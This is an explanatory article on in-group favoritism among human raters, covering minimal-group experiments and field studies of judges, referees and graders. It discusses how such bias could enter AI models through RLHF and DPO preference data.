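# In-group favoritism in human raters and its effect on what AI models learn to prefer

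## How a rater's judgment becomes a model's preference, and what counts as favoritism

In-group favoritism is the tendency to judge people, or outcomes that affect them, more kindly when those people belong to one's own group, such as a nationality, religion, political party or neighborhood. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, in laboratories and in settings where people judge others professionally, such as courts and sports. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies train language models partly on human ratings. Raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. If raters favor their own groups, the model may learn to favor those groups too.

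Suppose a city official asks a chatbot how to split a $1 million road-repair budget between an eastern and a western district. The model writes two answers that are clear and about equally well argued. Answer A gives the east $600,000 and the west $400,000, and answer B does the reverse. A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares such answers, picks A. She lives in the eastern district, so its residents (group 1) are her in-group and the western residents (group 2) are her out-group. The record of her choice doesn't include her reason for it.

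### From one choice to a trained model

Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They have it write two responses to a prompt and ask a rater which is better. The two responses, together with a record of the rater's choice, form a preference pair. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, developers usually then train a reward model on many of these pairs to give higher scores to the responses raters would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

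A reward model is typically a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect such numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. With r_A and r_B as the scores of the two answers:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

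If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73.

Developers have the raters' choices but not the scores, so training adjusts the scores until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, a reward model able to fit that pair exactly would score A about 1.0 higher than the other response, and any favoritism among those raters would be part of that difference.

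The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Similarly, a harsh rater who would give response A four points out of ten and response B three makes the same choice as a generous rater who would give them nine and eight, so a preference pair doesn't record general harshness. Harshness can still affect the data when developers collect scores instead of choices and average them across raters.

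In the reinforcement-learning step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the responses within the range where the scores are accurate. OpenAI followed this order for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced them, describes a reward model that predicts which output "our labelers would prefer". The reinforcement-learning step uses the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments, including on prompts that no rater saw.

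Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs and the same formula without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can supply the score. The implied score of a response is β × log(p_new / p_start), plus a term that cancels because it is equal for both responses. p_start is the probability that the starting model assigns to the response, p_new is the probability under the model in training, and the constant β sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the starting model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and makes larger changes when the implied scores favor the rejected one. The eastern rater's vote for A therefore trains the language model directly.

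Human judgments still matter in this process, even though developers now get many of their comparisons from other AI models. Lambert estimates that an AI judgment costs less than one cent and a human one costs a dollar or more, and notes that academic work finds the two perform comparably as training data. The leading laboratories nevertheless treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

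### Why a rating may follow the rater's group

Suppose eastern residents pick A more often than western residents do. At least four things could be going on.

One is personal gain. If the rater's own street is on the repair list, she may want A for her own benefit, without considering the rest of the district.

In-group favoritism means rating one outcome above another of equal merit because it benefits one's own group. An eastern rater who is about to move abroad gains nothing from smoother roads, but she may still prefer A because it is good for eastern people.

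A rater can make the same choice because of in-group knowledge, which is a better understanding of what helps or harms their own group. The rater may know that the only road to the eastern clinic floods every winter, which the official did not mention in the question. A western rater who knew about the flooding might well pick A too.

Finally, the groups may differ in taste or strictness. Easterners may like blunt answers, and A may happen to be blunter. Or Easterners may give higher marks to everything.

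Real cases mix these motives. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, working scientists score one another's grant applications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes reviewers who may want more money and attention for their own subfield and may also sincerely find work like their own more interesting. They also know that work best. Someone who saw only their scores could not tell whether self-interest, taste or expertise was behind them.

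### The match-effect test

Researchers can rule out some of the explanations if they know which group each rater belongs to and which group each outcome benefits. Suppose raters from both districts score many spending proposals on a ten-point scale, with the following averages (the numbers are invented):

| | Outcome benefits group 1 | Outcome benefits group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 raters | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
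| Group 2 raters | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

Even the western raters score the eastern proposals 0.2 higher than the western ones, perhaps because the eastern proposals are a little better. The eastern raters score them 1.0 higher. The match effect is the part of a rating that depends on whether the rater belongs to the group that the outcome affects. Here it is (6.0 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.3) = 0.8.

A group's general strictness does not change the match effect. If the western raters were half a point harsher on everything, their averages would be 5.0 and 4.8, the difference between them would still be 0.2, and the match effect would still be 0.8. Quality that everyone can see does not change it either, because it raises the scores in both rows equally. With preference pairs, each choice between A and B is already a comparison, so the match effect is the share of eastern raters who pick A minus the share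 of western raters who do.

Taste can be ruled out as an explanation only if the proposals are alike in everything except who benefits. If eastern proposals tend to be blunt and eastern raters like bluntness, a match effect will appear even without favoritism. An experimenter can prevent this by using each text twice, with the district names swapped. Ruling out personal gain also requires raters who are unaffected by the outcome.

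How proposals are assigned to raters also matters. If the strongest eastern proposals tend to go to eastern raters, the table will again show a match effect without any favoritism. The usual remedy is random assignment. *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism*, a study of Israeli small claims courts, relies on the effectively random assignment of cases to Arab and Jewish judges.

Even a clean match effect doesn't show which group of raters produces it, because the 0.8 is the sum of both groups' favoritism. If the eastern proposals are truly better by 0.2, the eastern raters are adding 0.8 to their own side and the western raters are neutral. If the true advantage is 0.6, each group is adding 0.4 to its own side. The table is consistent with both possibilities. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) has the same limit. It finds that basketball players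 are called for more fouls by referee crews of the opposite race, but its results do not establish which group of referees is responsible.

The test also does not separate favoring one's own group from penalizing the other. Researchers need a neutral baseline to do that. Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, got one by randomly giving graders exams with or without the students' names. They found that graders favored students of their own nationality and did not mark down the others.

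### Telling favoritism from knowledge

Favoritism is hardest to distinguish from in-group knowledge, because both depend on what the match effect measures. An eastern rater who adds 0.8 out of loyalty and one who adds 0.8 because they know about the flooded clinic road produce the same table.

In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016) matched the religion and caste of almost three million borrowers from a bank in India to those of the officers who headed their branches. The bank rotated its officers, so borrowers gained and lost an officer of their own group for reasons unrelated to their credit. New lending to a group rose by 6.5% when the officer belonged to it. Officers who lend out of loyalty should accept worse borrowers and end up with more bad loans, but in-group borrowers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to pay late, a drop of about 7% from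 the average rate. The improvement lasted after the officer had moved on, so officers were not just rolling over bad loans to hide them. Fisman and colleagues conclude that shared background mainly gave officers better information, or better means of getting loans repaid, though they say they cannot rule out every form of favoritism.

Their study also shows why a dataset should record the group of both parties. Members of small minorities seldom meet a loan officer of their own group. An analyst who knew only the borrowers' groups would see minorities getting less credit and infer discrimination against them, when the pattern could come from every group favoring its own members. Analysts could make the same mistake with annotation data that record who was affected but not who did the rating.

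The lending study could go further than the two-by-two table because it had repayment, an outside measure of whether the judgment had been right. The economist Danielle Li turned this into a general method in her work on the NIH. A draft of that work, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), models a reviewer who recommends an unrelated project when its expected quality exceeds some bar U, and a project close to the reviewer's own research when its expected quality exceeds U − B. The term B is bias, a private payoff from seeing the project funded regardless of its quality. Knowledge makes the reviewer's estimate of quality more accurate, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, whereas bias helps both.

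Li measured quality by later publications and citations and found effects of both expertise and bias. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise weakly outweigh the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association, excluding closely related reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. This figure is modest, but it counts against the natural first remedy for favoritism, which is to keep interested people away from the decision.

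### When favoritism is an error

"With merits held equal" assumes some standard of merit, and for many questions that people ask chatbots, it is unclear what the standard would be. The road budget, for example, has no citation count or repayment record. The standard depends partly on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, and the eastern rater's vote looks different under each.

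Raters may be an extension of the designers, hired to judge as the designers would if they had the time. OpenAI took this view with InstructGPT. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with their own judgments. On this view, a vote for A out of eastern loyalty is an error if the designers would have chosen B or called it a tie, and they are free to overrule it. But the standard is only as impartial as the designers, so if they share the raters' loyalty, votes based on it count as correct.

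Raters may instead supply evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, such as which split would prevent more accidents, favoritism is an error because it pulls the answer away from the truth. In-group knowledge, however, is then what the designers want from raters. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the philosophical view that a person's social position affects what they can know, and argues that often only the people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. The pool should therefore include raters from a wide range of situations, and the proportions matter less.

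If ratings are meant as evidence of a community's preferences, and easterners really do prefer the split that helps the east, then that preference is part of what the designers set out to measure. Removing it would make the measurement worse. The error would come from having too many easterners in the pool, so the proportions matter in this case.

Under the authority model, raters are like a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers, within reason, because they are a random and representative sample of the public. Speaking up for her own district is a recognized part of a legislator's job, and arguably of the eastern rater's too. It would be wrong, however, if the west had no voice in the pool, or if the counting method let a majority win every time. The analogy is imperfect. Coyne also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who likens political representatives to juries. Juries'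 verdicts carry weight partly because juries tend to get things right, and jurors aren't supposed to favor their neighbors.

Coyne advises choosing the raters' role by looking at the standard behind the question. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, the extension and authority roles are both defensible, but the evidence role is not. Who deserves the road money seems to be that kind of question, while whether the clinic road floods is a factual one. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate tasks, each with its own raters and instructions, which would at least prevent a single rating from combining a report about flooding with a vote for one's neighbors.

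Raters rarely get precise instructions. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater could read this as asking them to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or fall back on their own values.

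## Laboratory experiments on judging outcomes for one's own group

Loan officers and grant reviewers know things about their own groups that outsiders don't, so it is hard to separate loyalty from knowledge in their decisions. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing groups. If two strangers are both in the "blue" group because each drew a blue slip, neither knows anything useful about the other, so in-group knowledge can't explain why one favors the other.

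### The minimal group experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind are by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues looked for discrimination between groups that had no history of hostility and nothing to compete for. According to Otten's 2016 review, *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, the researchers planned to start with almost meaningless groups and add features one by one until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before they had added any.

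The participants were schoolboys of 14 and 15. In one version they guessed how many dots a screen had shown, and in another they chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy in private that his answers had placed him in, for example, the Klee group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, explains that the experimenters had actually assigned the boys at random. No boy knew who else was in his group.

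Each boy then filled in a booklet of payoff matrices, each a row of paired numbers. In each matrix he picked one pair, which gave the first number of points to one anonymous boy and the second to another. He knew only their code numbers and groups. He never gave points to himself, though according to an online textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the boys expected the points to determine what each of them would earn.

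One matrix ran in thirteen steps from 7 and 1 to 19 and 25. These are five of the steps:

| In-group boy gets | Out-group boy gets | Total | In-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | 1 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |

A boy who wanted as much as possible for his own group would choose 19 and 25, which also gives the two boys the most in total. A boy who cared only about equality would choose 13 and 13. With each step from there toward 7 and 1, the in-group boy loses one point and the out-group boy loses two, so the in-group boy's lead grows by one. Anyone who prefers 11 and 9 to 12 and 11 gives up a point of his own group's money to put the other group further behind.

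Tajfel and colleagues found that the combined payout to both groups had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Profit for their own group had some effect, but the size of its lead over the other group had the clearest effect, even when a wider lead meant less money for the in-group. Otten describes fairness as a strong influence too, and says that the wish for a lead outweighed the wish for in-group profit only in some instances. The standard scores are averages across participants, so they don't show whether a tendency was weak in everyone or strong in a few people.

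Participants favored their own group even when it had nothing to lose. Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that participants dividing money between two people chose close to the largest possible total when both recipients belonged to their own group, but a smaller total when both belonged to the other group.

The boys may have favored their own group because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, since the experimenters mentioned groups and then handed out a booklet about them. Tajfel and Turner reply that in reports after the sessions, participants had no common idea of the appropriate way to behave. Only a tiny minority guessed the hypothesis, and they didn't always act on it. Tajfel also argued that even if the mention of groups served as a hint, it could have led people to divide the money fairly, so researchers would still need to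 explain why it so readily led them to compete.

Rating model outputs is closer to judging the quality of work than to dividing money. Tajfel and Turner describe an experiment by Turner in which 144 male undergraduates discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another group's. The arts students, who believed the task measured an ability important to them, were more biased toward their own group's work than the science students, who did not believe this. But the students had helped produce their own group's work, so pride in their own performance may explain part of the bias.

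### How large the effect is

Tajfel's participants divided money between other people. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) tested whether group identity still matters when people's own money is at stake. They formed groups by painting preferences or by a random draw, let participants in some treatments solve a problem with their group over online chat, and then had pairs of participants play up to 24 short games for real money.

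To analyze the choices they used a model in which people care about a weighted mix of two payoffs:

value of an outcome = w × (partner's payoff) + (1 − w) × (own payoff)

The weight w can depend on whether a player earns more or less than the partner. When the player earns more, a positive w means that the player would give up some money to help the partner, which Chen and Li call charity. When the player earns less, a negative w means that the player would give up some money to reduce the partner's earnings, which they call envy. Charity was 47% greater toward in-group partners than toward out-group partners, and envy was 93% smaller. For example, if w for an out-group partner were 0.30 when ahead and −0.10 when behind (invented numbers), w for an in-group partner would be about 0.44 and −0.007. Players were also 19% more likely to reward an in-group partner for good behavior and 13% less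 likely to punish one for bad behavior.

These are large differences for groups that had existed for less than an afternoon, but other experiments with the players' own money found little effect. Chen and Li cite work by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which minimal groups made no statistically detectable difference to cooperation unless the experimenters made the groups more salient. Eckel and Grossman found that a team label alone could not overcome self-interest, but solving problems together raised cooperation.

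The meta-analysis *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) found that people cooperated more with in-group members, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If decisions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an in-group member would be more generous than a randomly chosen decision about an out-group member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

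The effect was 0.42 when the people involved depended on each other's choices, but 0.19 when they didn't, as in a dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give another. This difference matters for raters. The effect was also stronger when both sides knew each other's group than when only one did, and when they chose at the same time instead of in turn. Balliet and colleagues concluded that people were mostly helping their own group rather than trying to hurt the other one.

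Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and shown that its size varies. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, who found that favoritism increases most consistently when group identity becomes more salient, such as through a sense of shared fate. Reminders of loyalty or competition also increase it, and reminders of equality reduce it. Most of the samples were white, middle-class students in rich countries. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) studied a much broader sample in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* and found favoritism in every country, at different strengths. An earlier comparison found more favoritism in American than in Japanese participants.

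Favoritism toward an invented group may not predict favoritism toward a real one. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, observed the minimal group effect in a racially diverse sample of children, but children who favored their invented group more did not show a stronger preference for a racial group. People also respond to degrees of closeness, which an analyst would miss by coding each person only as in-group or out-group. *People like to share* (2026), from the German science news service idw, describes a 25-nation experiment in which participants shared more with people from countries whose culture was more similar to theirs.

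### Bystanders who judge other people's conduct

The person rating a chatbot's advice is a bystander, because the advice affects other people. Economists study bystanders with the third-party punishment game. One player treats another fairly or unfairly, usually by dividing some money, and a third player with no stake in the division can pay to fine the first.

Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran this game with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. Science Update's *In-Group Altruism* (2006) explains that a bystander could fine one person for being unfair to another. Bystanders protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whichever group the offender came from. Potential offenders expected leniency from a bystander of their own group, and they were unfair more often when they had one.

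This is a match effect in moral judgment, but the groups were real and had a history, so the result can't be attributed to membership alone. Goette, Huffman and Meier make this point about studies of clans and ethnic groups in general, and explain that random assignment allows a causal conclusion. Their study of Swiss Army platoons, which Chen and Li summarize, also found harsher punishment when an offense hurt a member of the bystander's platoon. *Group Membership Modulates the Neural Circuitry Underlying Third Party Punishment* (Morese, Rabellino and colleagues, 2016) found similar protection of in-group members when the groups were nationalities.

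Some studies find the reverse. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports that Gitanos, members of Spain's Roma minority, punished wrongdoers from their own group more harshly when they played in mixed groups, and cites other experiments with the same pattern. People may do this because they hold their own group to a higher standard when they will have to keep cooperating with its members. In the usual bystander game, though, most results agree with those from Papua New Guinea.

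Group membership may also affect punishment differently from generosity. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, a 2024 study, included people with no group label as a baseline. Participants punished out-group members more than these neutral people, but did not punish in-group members significantly less. This suggests hostility to outsiders, whereas Balliet and colleagues found mainly favoritism toward insiders. The difference may be partly an artifact, because participants rarely punished anyone after an equal division, which made leniency toward in-group members hard to detect.

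### When the judge stands to gain

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same case materials. In a suit for $100,000, the plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher than the defendants'. The plaintiffs' guesses of what the real judge had awarded were also about $14,500 higher, although an accurate guess earned a bonus. The participants' stake in the case had apparently changed what they believed, as well as what they asked for.

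James Konow's *Fair Shares* (2000) tested whether having a stake changes how people divide money. Students earned money together by preparing letters for mailing. Some then divided the earnings between themselves and a partner, while others received a fixed fee to divide the earnings of two strangers. Those dividing strangers' earnings largely followed the standard of rewarding each person for the effort they had chosen to make. Those dividing their own earnings tended to take more than that standard allowed.

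Self-interest is enough to explain all of this, so none of it is evidence of in-group favoritism. But people can act on both motives at once. Otten describes experiments by Harvey and Bourhis in which each participant divided play money between themselves, their own group and another group. Participants gave the most to themselves, and gave more of the rest to their own group than to the other.

### Loyalty, or something else

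Tajfel and Turner explained the minimal group results with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Putting their own group ahead makes both the group and themselves look better by comparison. In the original experiment, the boys could compare the Klee and Kandinsky groups only by money.

A rival explanation is that people expect favors in return. Each boy's pay depended on what the others gave him, so a boy who assumed that group members look after each other had a selfish reason to favor his own group. Yamagishi and Kiyonari tested this with a two-player cooperation game. People cooperated more with their own group when both players moved at once, but not when they moved first and believed that their partner would respond. A player who can count on a direct response has less need for a group's habit of mutual help. The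 meta-analysis fits this account fairly well, since favoritism was about twice as large where people depended on each other. The effect of 0.19 where they did not suggests that expected favors don't fully explain favoritism, though people may carry the habit of expecting favors into situations where none can come.

Favoritism may not require groups. Two people in the Klee group also have something in common, and Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, tested whether that alone is enough to produce favoritism. They kept the arbitrary choices and coin tosses of the classic design but never divided anyone into groups. Participants allocated money to individuals whose results had matched or differed from their own. In a talk about the work, *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey reports that the results resembled those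 of minimal group experiments, in online samples of 238 British participants each. In a simpler task, people gave 43.1% more to someone whose arbitrary result matched theirs.

In 1973, by contrast, Billig and Tajfel found that an explicitly random division into groups produced more discrimination than similarity without groups. Both findings could be right, because similarity may have its own effect and a group label may add to it. Deschrijver and Ramsey do not claim that groups are unimportant. Their result makes any feature that a rater of AI answers happens to share with the person in the prompt a possible source of bias.

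Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, argue that individual propensities could be a key explanation for group bias, more so than the history or nature of the social division. On that view, some people would favor almost any group they were put in, while others would favor none.

### Groups that favor other groups

Members of disadvantaged groups sometimes rate a more powerful group above their own. Tajfel and Turner reviewed decades of such findings, including studies of Black Americans, French Canadians and Māori. They thought this happened when people accepted a status order as legitimate, and they noted that by the 1970s the same groups were increasingly rejecting their earlier negative views of themselves. In a more recent survey, *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries*, 12,339 people on average described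 Western Europeans as more competent but less warm than their own nation.

People who hold those stereotypes may still give money to their own side. In the Harvey and Bourhis experiments, poor groups favored themselves whether the experimenters presented wealth as luck or as merit, while rich groups did so strongly only when it was presented as merit. Chen and Li describe a study in Vietnamese villages where the Khmer, a poor minority, strongly favored their own group. The Vietnamese majority and the richer Chinese minority did not favor their own groups over the Khmer, but they did favor their own groups over each other.

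The match-effect test can miss out-group favoritism. Suppose that eastern and western proposals are equally good, but the east has higher status and raters from both districts add half a point to eastern proposals. The eastern raters are favoring their in-group and the western raters their out-group. The difference between the two columns is 0.5 in both rows of the table, so the match effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the ratings look just as they would if the eastern proposals were better. An analyst could detect the bias only with an outside measure of merit, or by swapping the district names on identical texts.

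### What carries over to a paid rater

A company pays a rater the same amount whichever answer wins. In this respect the rater is much like Tajfel's participants, who gave money only to others and did so in private. The minimal group experiments are therefore evidence that removing personal gain is not enough to make a judge neutral.

Expected favors should matter less for a rater, because the people in the prompt don't know who the rater is, can't return the kindness, and may not exist. The figure of 0.19 from situations without mutual dependence is therefore a better starting point than 0.32 or 0.42. Roughly, a rater who leaned toward the in-group by that much, and whose impressions of each answer varied along a bell curve, would choose the in-group's answer about 55 times in 100 when the two answers were equally good. If raters in the other group favored their own group by the same amount,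 the match effect would be about 11 percentage points.

There are two reasons to think this estimate is too low. Generosity in a dictator game costs the giver money, but a rater can favor the in-group without losing any. Participants choosing from a payoff matrix can also pick an even split, whereas a rater who must choose between two answers may have no way to record a tie, so a slight lean can decide the outcome.

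Other features of rating work should weaken the effect. Experimenters gave participants a group label and almost no other information, and Otten mentions the criticism that this draws unrealistic attention to the label. A rater reading two long answers about tax forms may never notice that a group is involved, and a rater who does notice also has clarity and accuracy to consider. The kind of judgment may matter too. Otten reports that mere group labels reliably affect how people hand out rewards and positive evaluations, but not how they assign punishments and negative ones. Favoritism may therefore be more likely when raters pick the more helpful answer than when they flag a harmful one, although Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that only some experiments find this asymmetry.

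If Kranton and Sanders are right about individual propensities, the average also predicts any particular set of ratings poorly. A small team could include several people who consistently favor their own groups, or none, and one could not tell which from its members' nationalities and politics.

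## Field records of referees, judges and graders

Referees, competition judges, examiners and court judges evaluate other people as part of a job that requires them to be neutral. That makes them a closer comparison for AI raters than students dividing points in a laboratory. Their decisions also affect real careers, grades and lawsuits. But nobody has held merit equal, so researchers need some feature of the setting that controls for it, such as several judges scoring the same performance or a court that assigns cases without regard to ethnicity.

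### Several judges watching one performance

A figure skating panel has judges from several countries, who all score the same skate. If the French judge gives a French skater a higher score than the other judges do, the skater's ability can't be the reason. After adjusting for how generous that judge usually is, the analyst can treat the remaining difference as a match effect (the effect of the judge and skater sharing a nationality).

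*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping give higher scores to athletes from their own countries. In the skating sample, which covered 16 events over two seasons, judges ranked their compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, where the standard deviation measures how much judges typically differ over a single performance. A sample of 20 to 25 performances is enough to detect a bias this large with statistical confidence, according to *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012).

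Later work has found the same tendency in many sports. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of favoritism toward compatriots, and 28 reported at least some sign of it. Half of the 34 didn't account for how lenient each judge was in general. The twelve with the best controls found favoritism in skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics, but not in acrobatic or trampoline gymnastics. Where researchers used comparable units, the favoritism ranged from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation among judges' scores for the same performance.

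The same bias can look trivial or serious depending on the unit used to measure it. *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias* (2018) reports that ski jumping judges add about 0.07 style points for a compatriot, and calls this rather small because it is only one-twelfth of the standard deviation of style points. But that standard deviation includes the difference between good and bad jumps. Judges' scores for the same jump vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, according to a Science Norway article on another study of the sport. A bias of 0.07 points is almost a quarter of that. The article puts the bias of Russian judges at 0.22 points, about three-quarters of the same standard deviation.

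The most detailed recent figures come from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large snow channel and each judge gives a score of up to 100. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) analyzed 29,383 scores that 55 judges gave to 5,305 runs. Before a rule change in the 2018/19 season, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did, about 16% or 17% of the standard deviation of scores within a run. On a panel of five, an unbiased judge would give a compatriot the panel's highest score 20% of the time, but in men's events the share was 28.1%.

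Averages like these can hide large differences between individuals. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) estimates each judge's bias separately and argues that some should probably never judge again, whether or not their bias is intentional.

### Referees and foul calls

Basketball referees work different games, so a study of them depends on how the league assigns them. The National Basketball Association (NBA) told Price and Wolfers that it assigns its three-person crews to regular-season games without considering the teams' characteristics. They checked this and found no relation between the number of white referees and the number of black players in the starting lineups.

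Their data covered 266,984 appearances by individual players between 1991 and 2004. As the number of white referees in a crew rose from zero to three, black players' foul rate rose by 0.12 to 0.21 fouls per 48 minutes relative to white players', an increase of 2.5% to 4.5%. Small differences add up over the many calls in a game. In a typical game, where one team has about one more black starter than the other, replacing one referee with one of the other race changed a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point.

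Players might behave differently in front of referees of another race, which could produce the same pattern without biased calls. If they became more aggressive, they should also have made more steals and blocks, but they made fewer. Their free-throw accuracy, which referees do not influence, stayed the same.

The official statistics don't record which referee called each foul. Black players had about the same foul rate whether the crew was mostly white or mostly black, while white players had a lower rate under mostly white crews. This looks like white referees being lenient with white players but, as with the road-budget ratings, the averages can't confirm which group is responsible.

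### Favoring one's own or penalizing others

The exam-grading experiment by Feld and colleagues could separate favoritism from hostility because some of the exams had no names on them. Suppose a Dutch grader marks exams by Dutch and German students of equal ability, with these averages (the numbers are invented):

| | Name hidden | Name visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
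| German students | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The grader favors Dutch students and treats German students neutrally. If visible names had instead left the Dutch average at 6.0 and lowered the German one to 5.7, the grader would be penalizing outsiders. The match effect is 0.3 in both cases. Feld and colleagues call the first pattern endophilia and the second exophobia. They also allow for graders who favor outsiders or are harder on their own group.

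They ran their experiment at Maastricht University in the Netherlands in June 2012. Exam supervisors placed yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, telling those students to write only their ID numbers. Because the university assigned seats by ID number within each course, students with and without a sheet were alike on average. The sample contained 1,495 exams and 42 graders, who had no incentive to favor any nationality.

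Students who shared the grader's nationality scored 0.17 standard deviations higher when their names were visible, according to a passage that Club Troppo's *Discrimination or favouritism* (2013) quotes from Feld and colleagues' paper. On average, graders did not mark down students of other nationalities. The effect may have been larger for students whom graders recognized as compatriots, because names are an imperfect clue to nationality. When the researchers showed a sample of names to nine staff members, the staff correctly identified only about 65% of the German and Dutch ones.

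The staff guessed gender correctly 90% of the time, yet the experiment found no favoritism by gender on average. This may partly be because graders can guess gender from handwriting, which would make the nameless exams a weaker baseline. Feld and colleagues also found both favoritism and discrimination among individual graders, by gender as well as by nationality.

Sports judges also seem to help their compatriots more than they hurt their compatriots' rivals. Of the six studies in Braeunig's review that tested whether judges mark down those rivals, one found such an effect while controlling for leniency. The effect was 5% to 7% of the standard deviation within a performance and appeared in two of six gymnastics disciplines. A study of surfing found a substantial effect but did not control for leniency. Surfers compete in head-to-head heats, so a judge knows whose loss would help a compatriot.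 Judges marked rivals down when the compatriot was in danger of losing, and did so less when the compatriot was already ahead.

People who compare two AI answers are in much the same position as the surfing judges. If one answer helps the rater's group and the other helps another group, adding 0.3 to the first answer's score has the same effect on the choice as subtracting 0.3 from the second's. Favoring insiders and penalizing outsiders lead to different choices only when one answer benefits neither group. A rater who favors insiders will prefer the in-group's answer to the neutral one, and a rater who penalizes outsiders will prefer the neutral answer to the out-group's.

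### Two court systems with different results

Courts have a stronger norm against favoritism than most workplaces, and large studies of them disagree about whether judges follow it.

*Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism*, by the economists Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman, covers cases that Israeli small claims courts assigned effectively at random to Arab and Jewish judges from 2000 to 2004. Judges favored their own group, and the bias was much stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the preceding year.

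*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The researchers used a neural network to infer the gender and religion of judges and defendants from their names, and relied on courts assigning cases almost at random. Overall, defendants did no better in front of a judge who shared their gender, religion or last name, which the researchers used as a rough indicator of caste. With so many cases, the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. The network must have misclassified some names, which would make any bias look smaller, but occasional errors would not hide a large bias.

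### What could explain the difference

Conflict is the most obvious possible cause. The Israeli data come from years of intense violence, and the link between the bias and local terrorism fits the laboratory finding that people favor their group more when membership is salient. But if conflict is the cause, its effect can last for years. Shayo and Zussman (2017) found in *Conflict and the persistence of ethnic bias* that the bias did not generally fade in 2007–2010, after the violence had fallen. It also remained stronger in places that had suffered more violence, apparently for reasons other than the judges' personal exposure to it.

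Evidence from India is mixed on whether judges show more bias when identity is salient. In the 2023 version of their paper, Ash and colleagues report a small religious bias during Ramadan and some favoritism when judge and defendant shared a rare last name. In the abstract of the journal article, however, they report no bias based on gender or religion, even in settings where identity might be especially salient.

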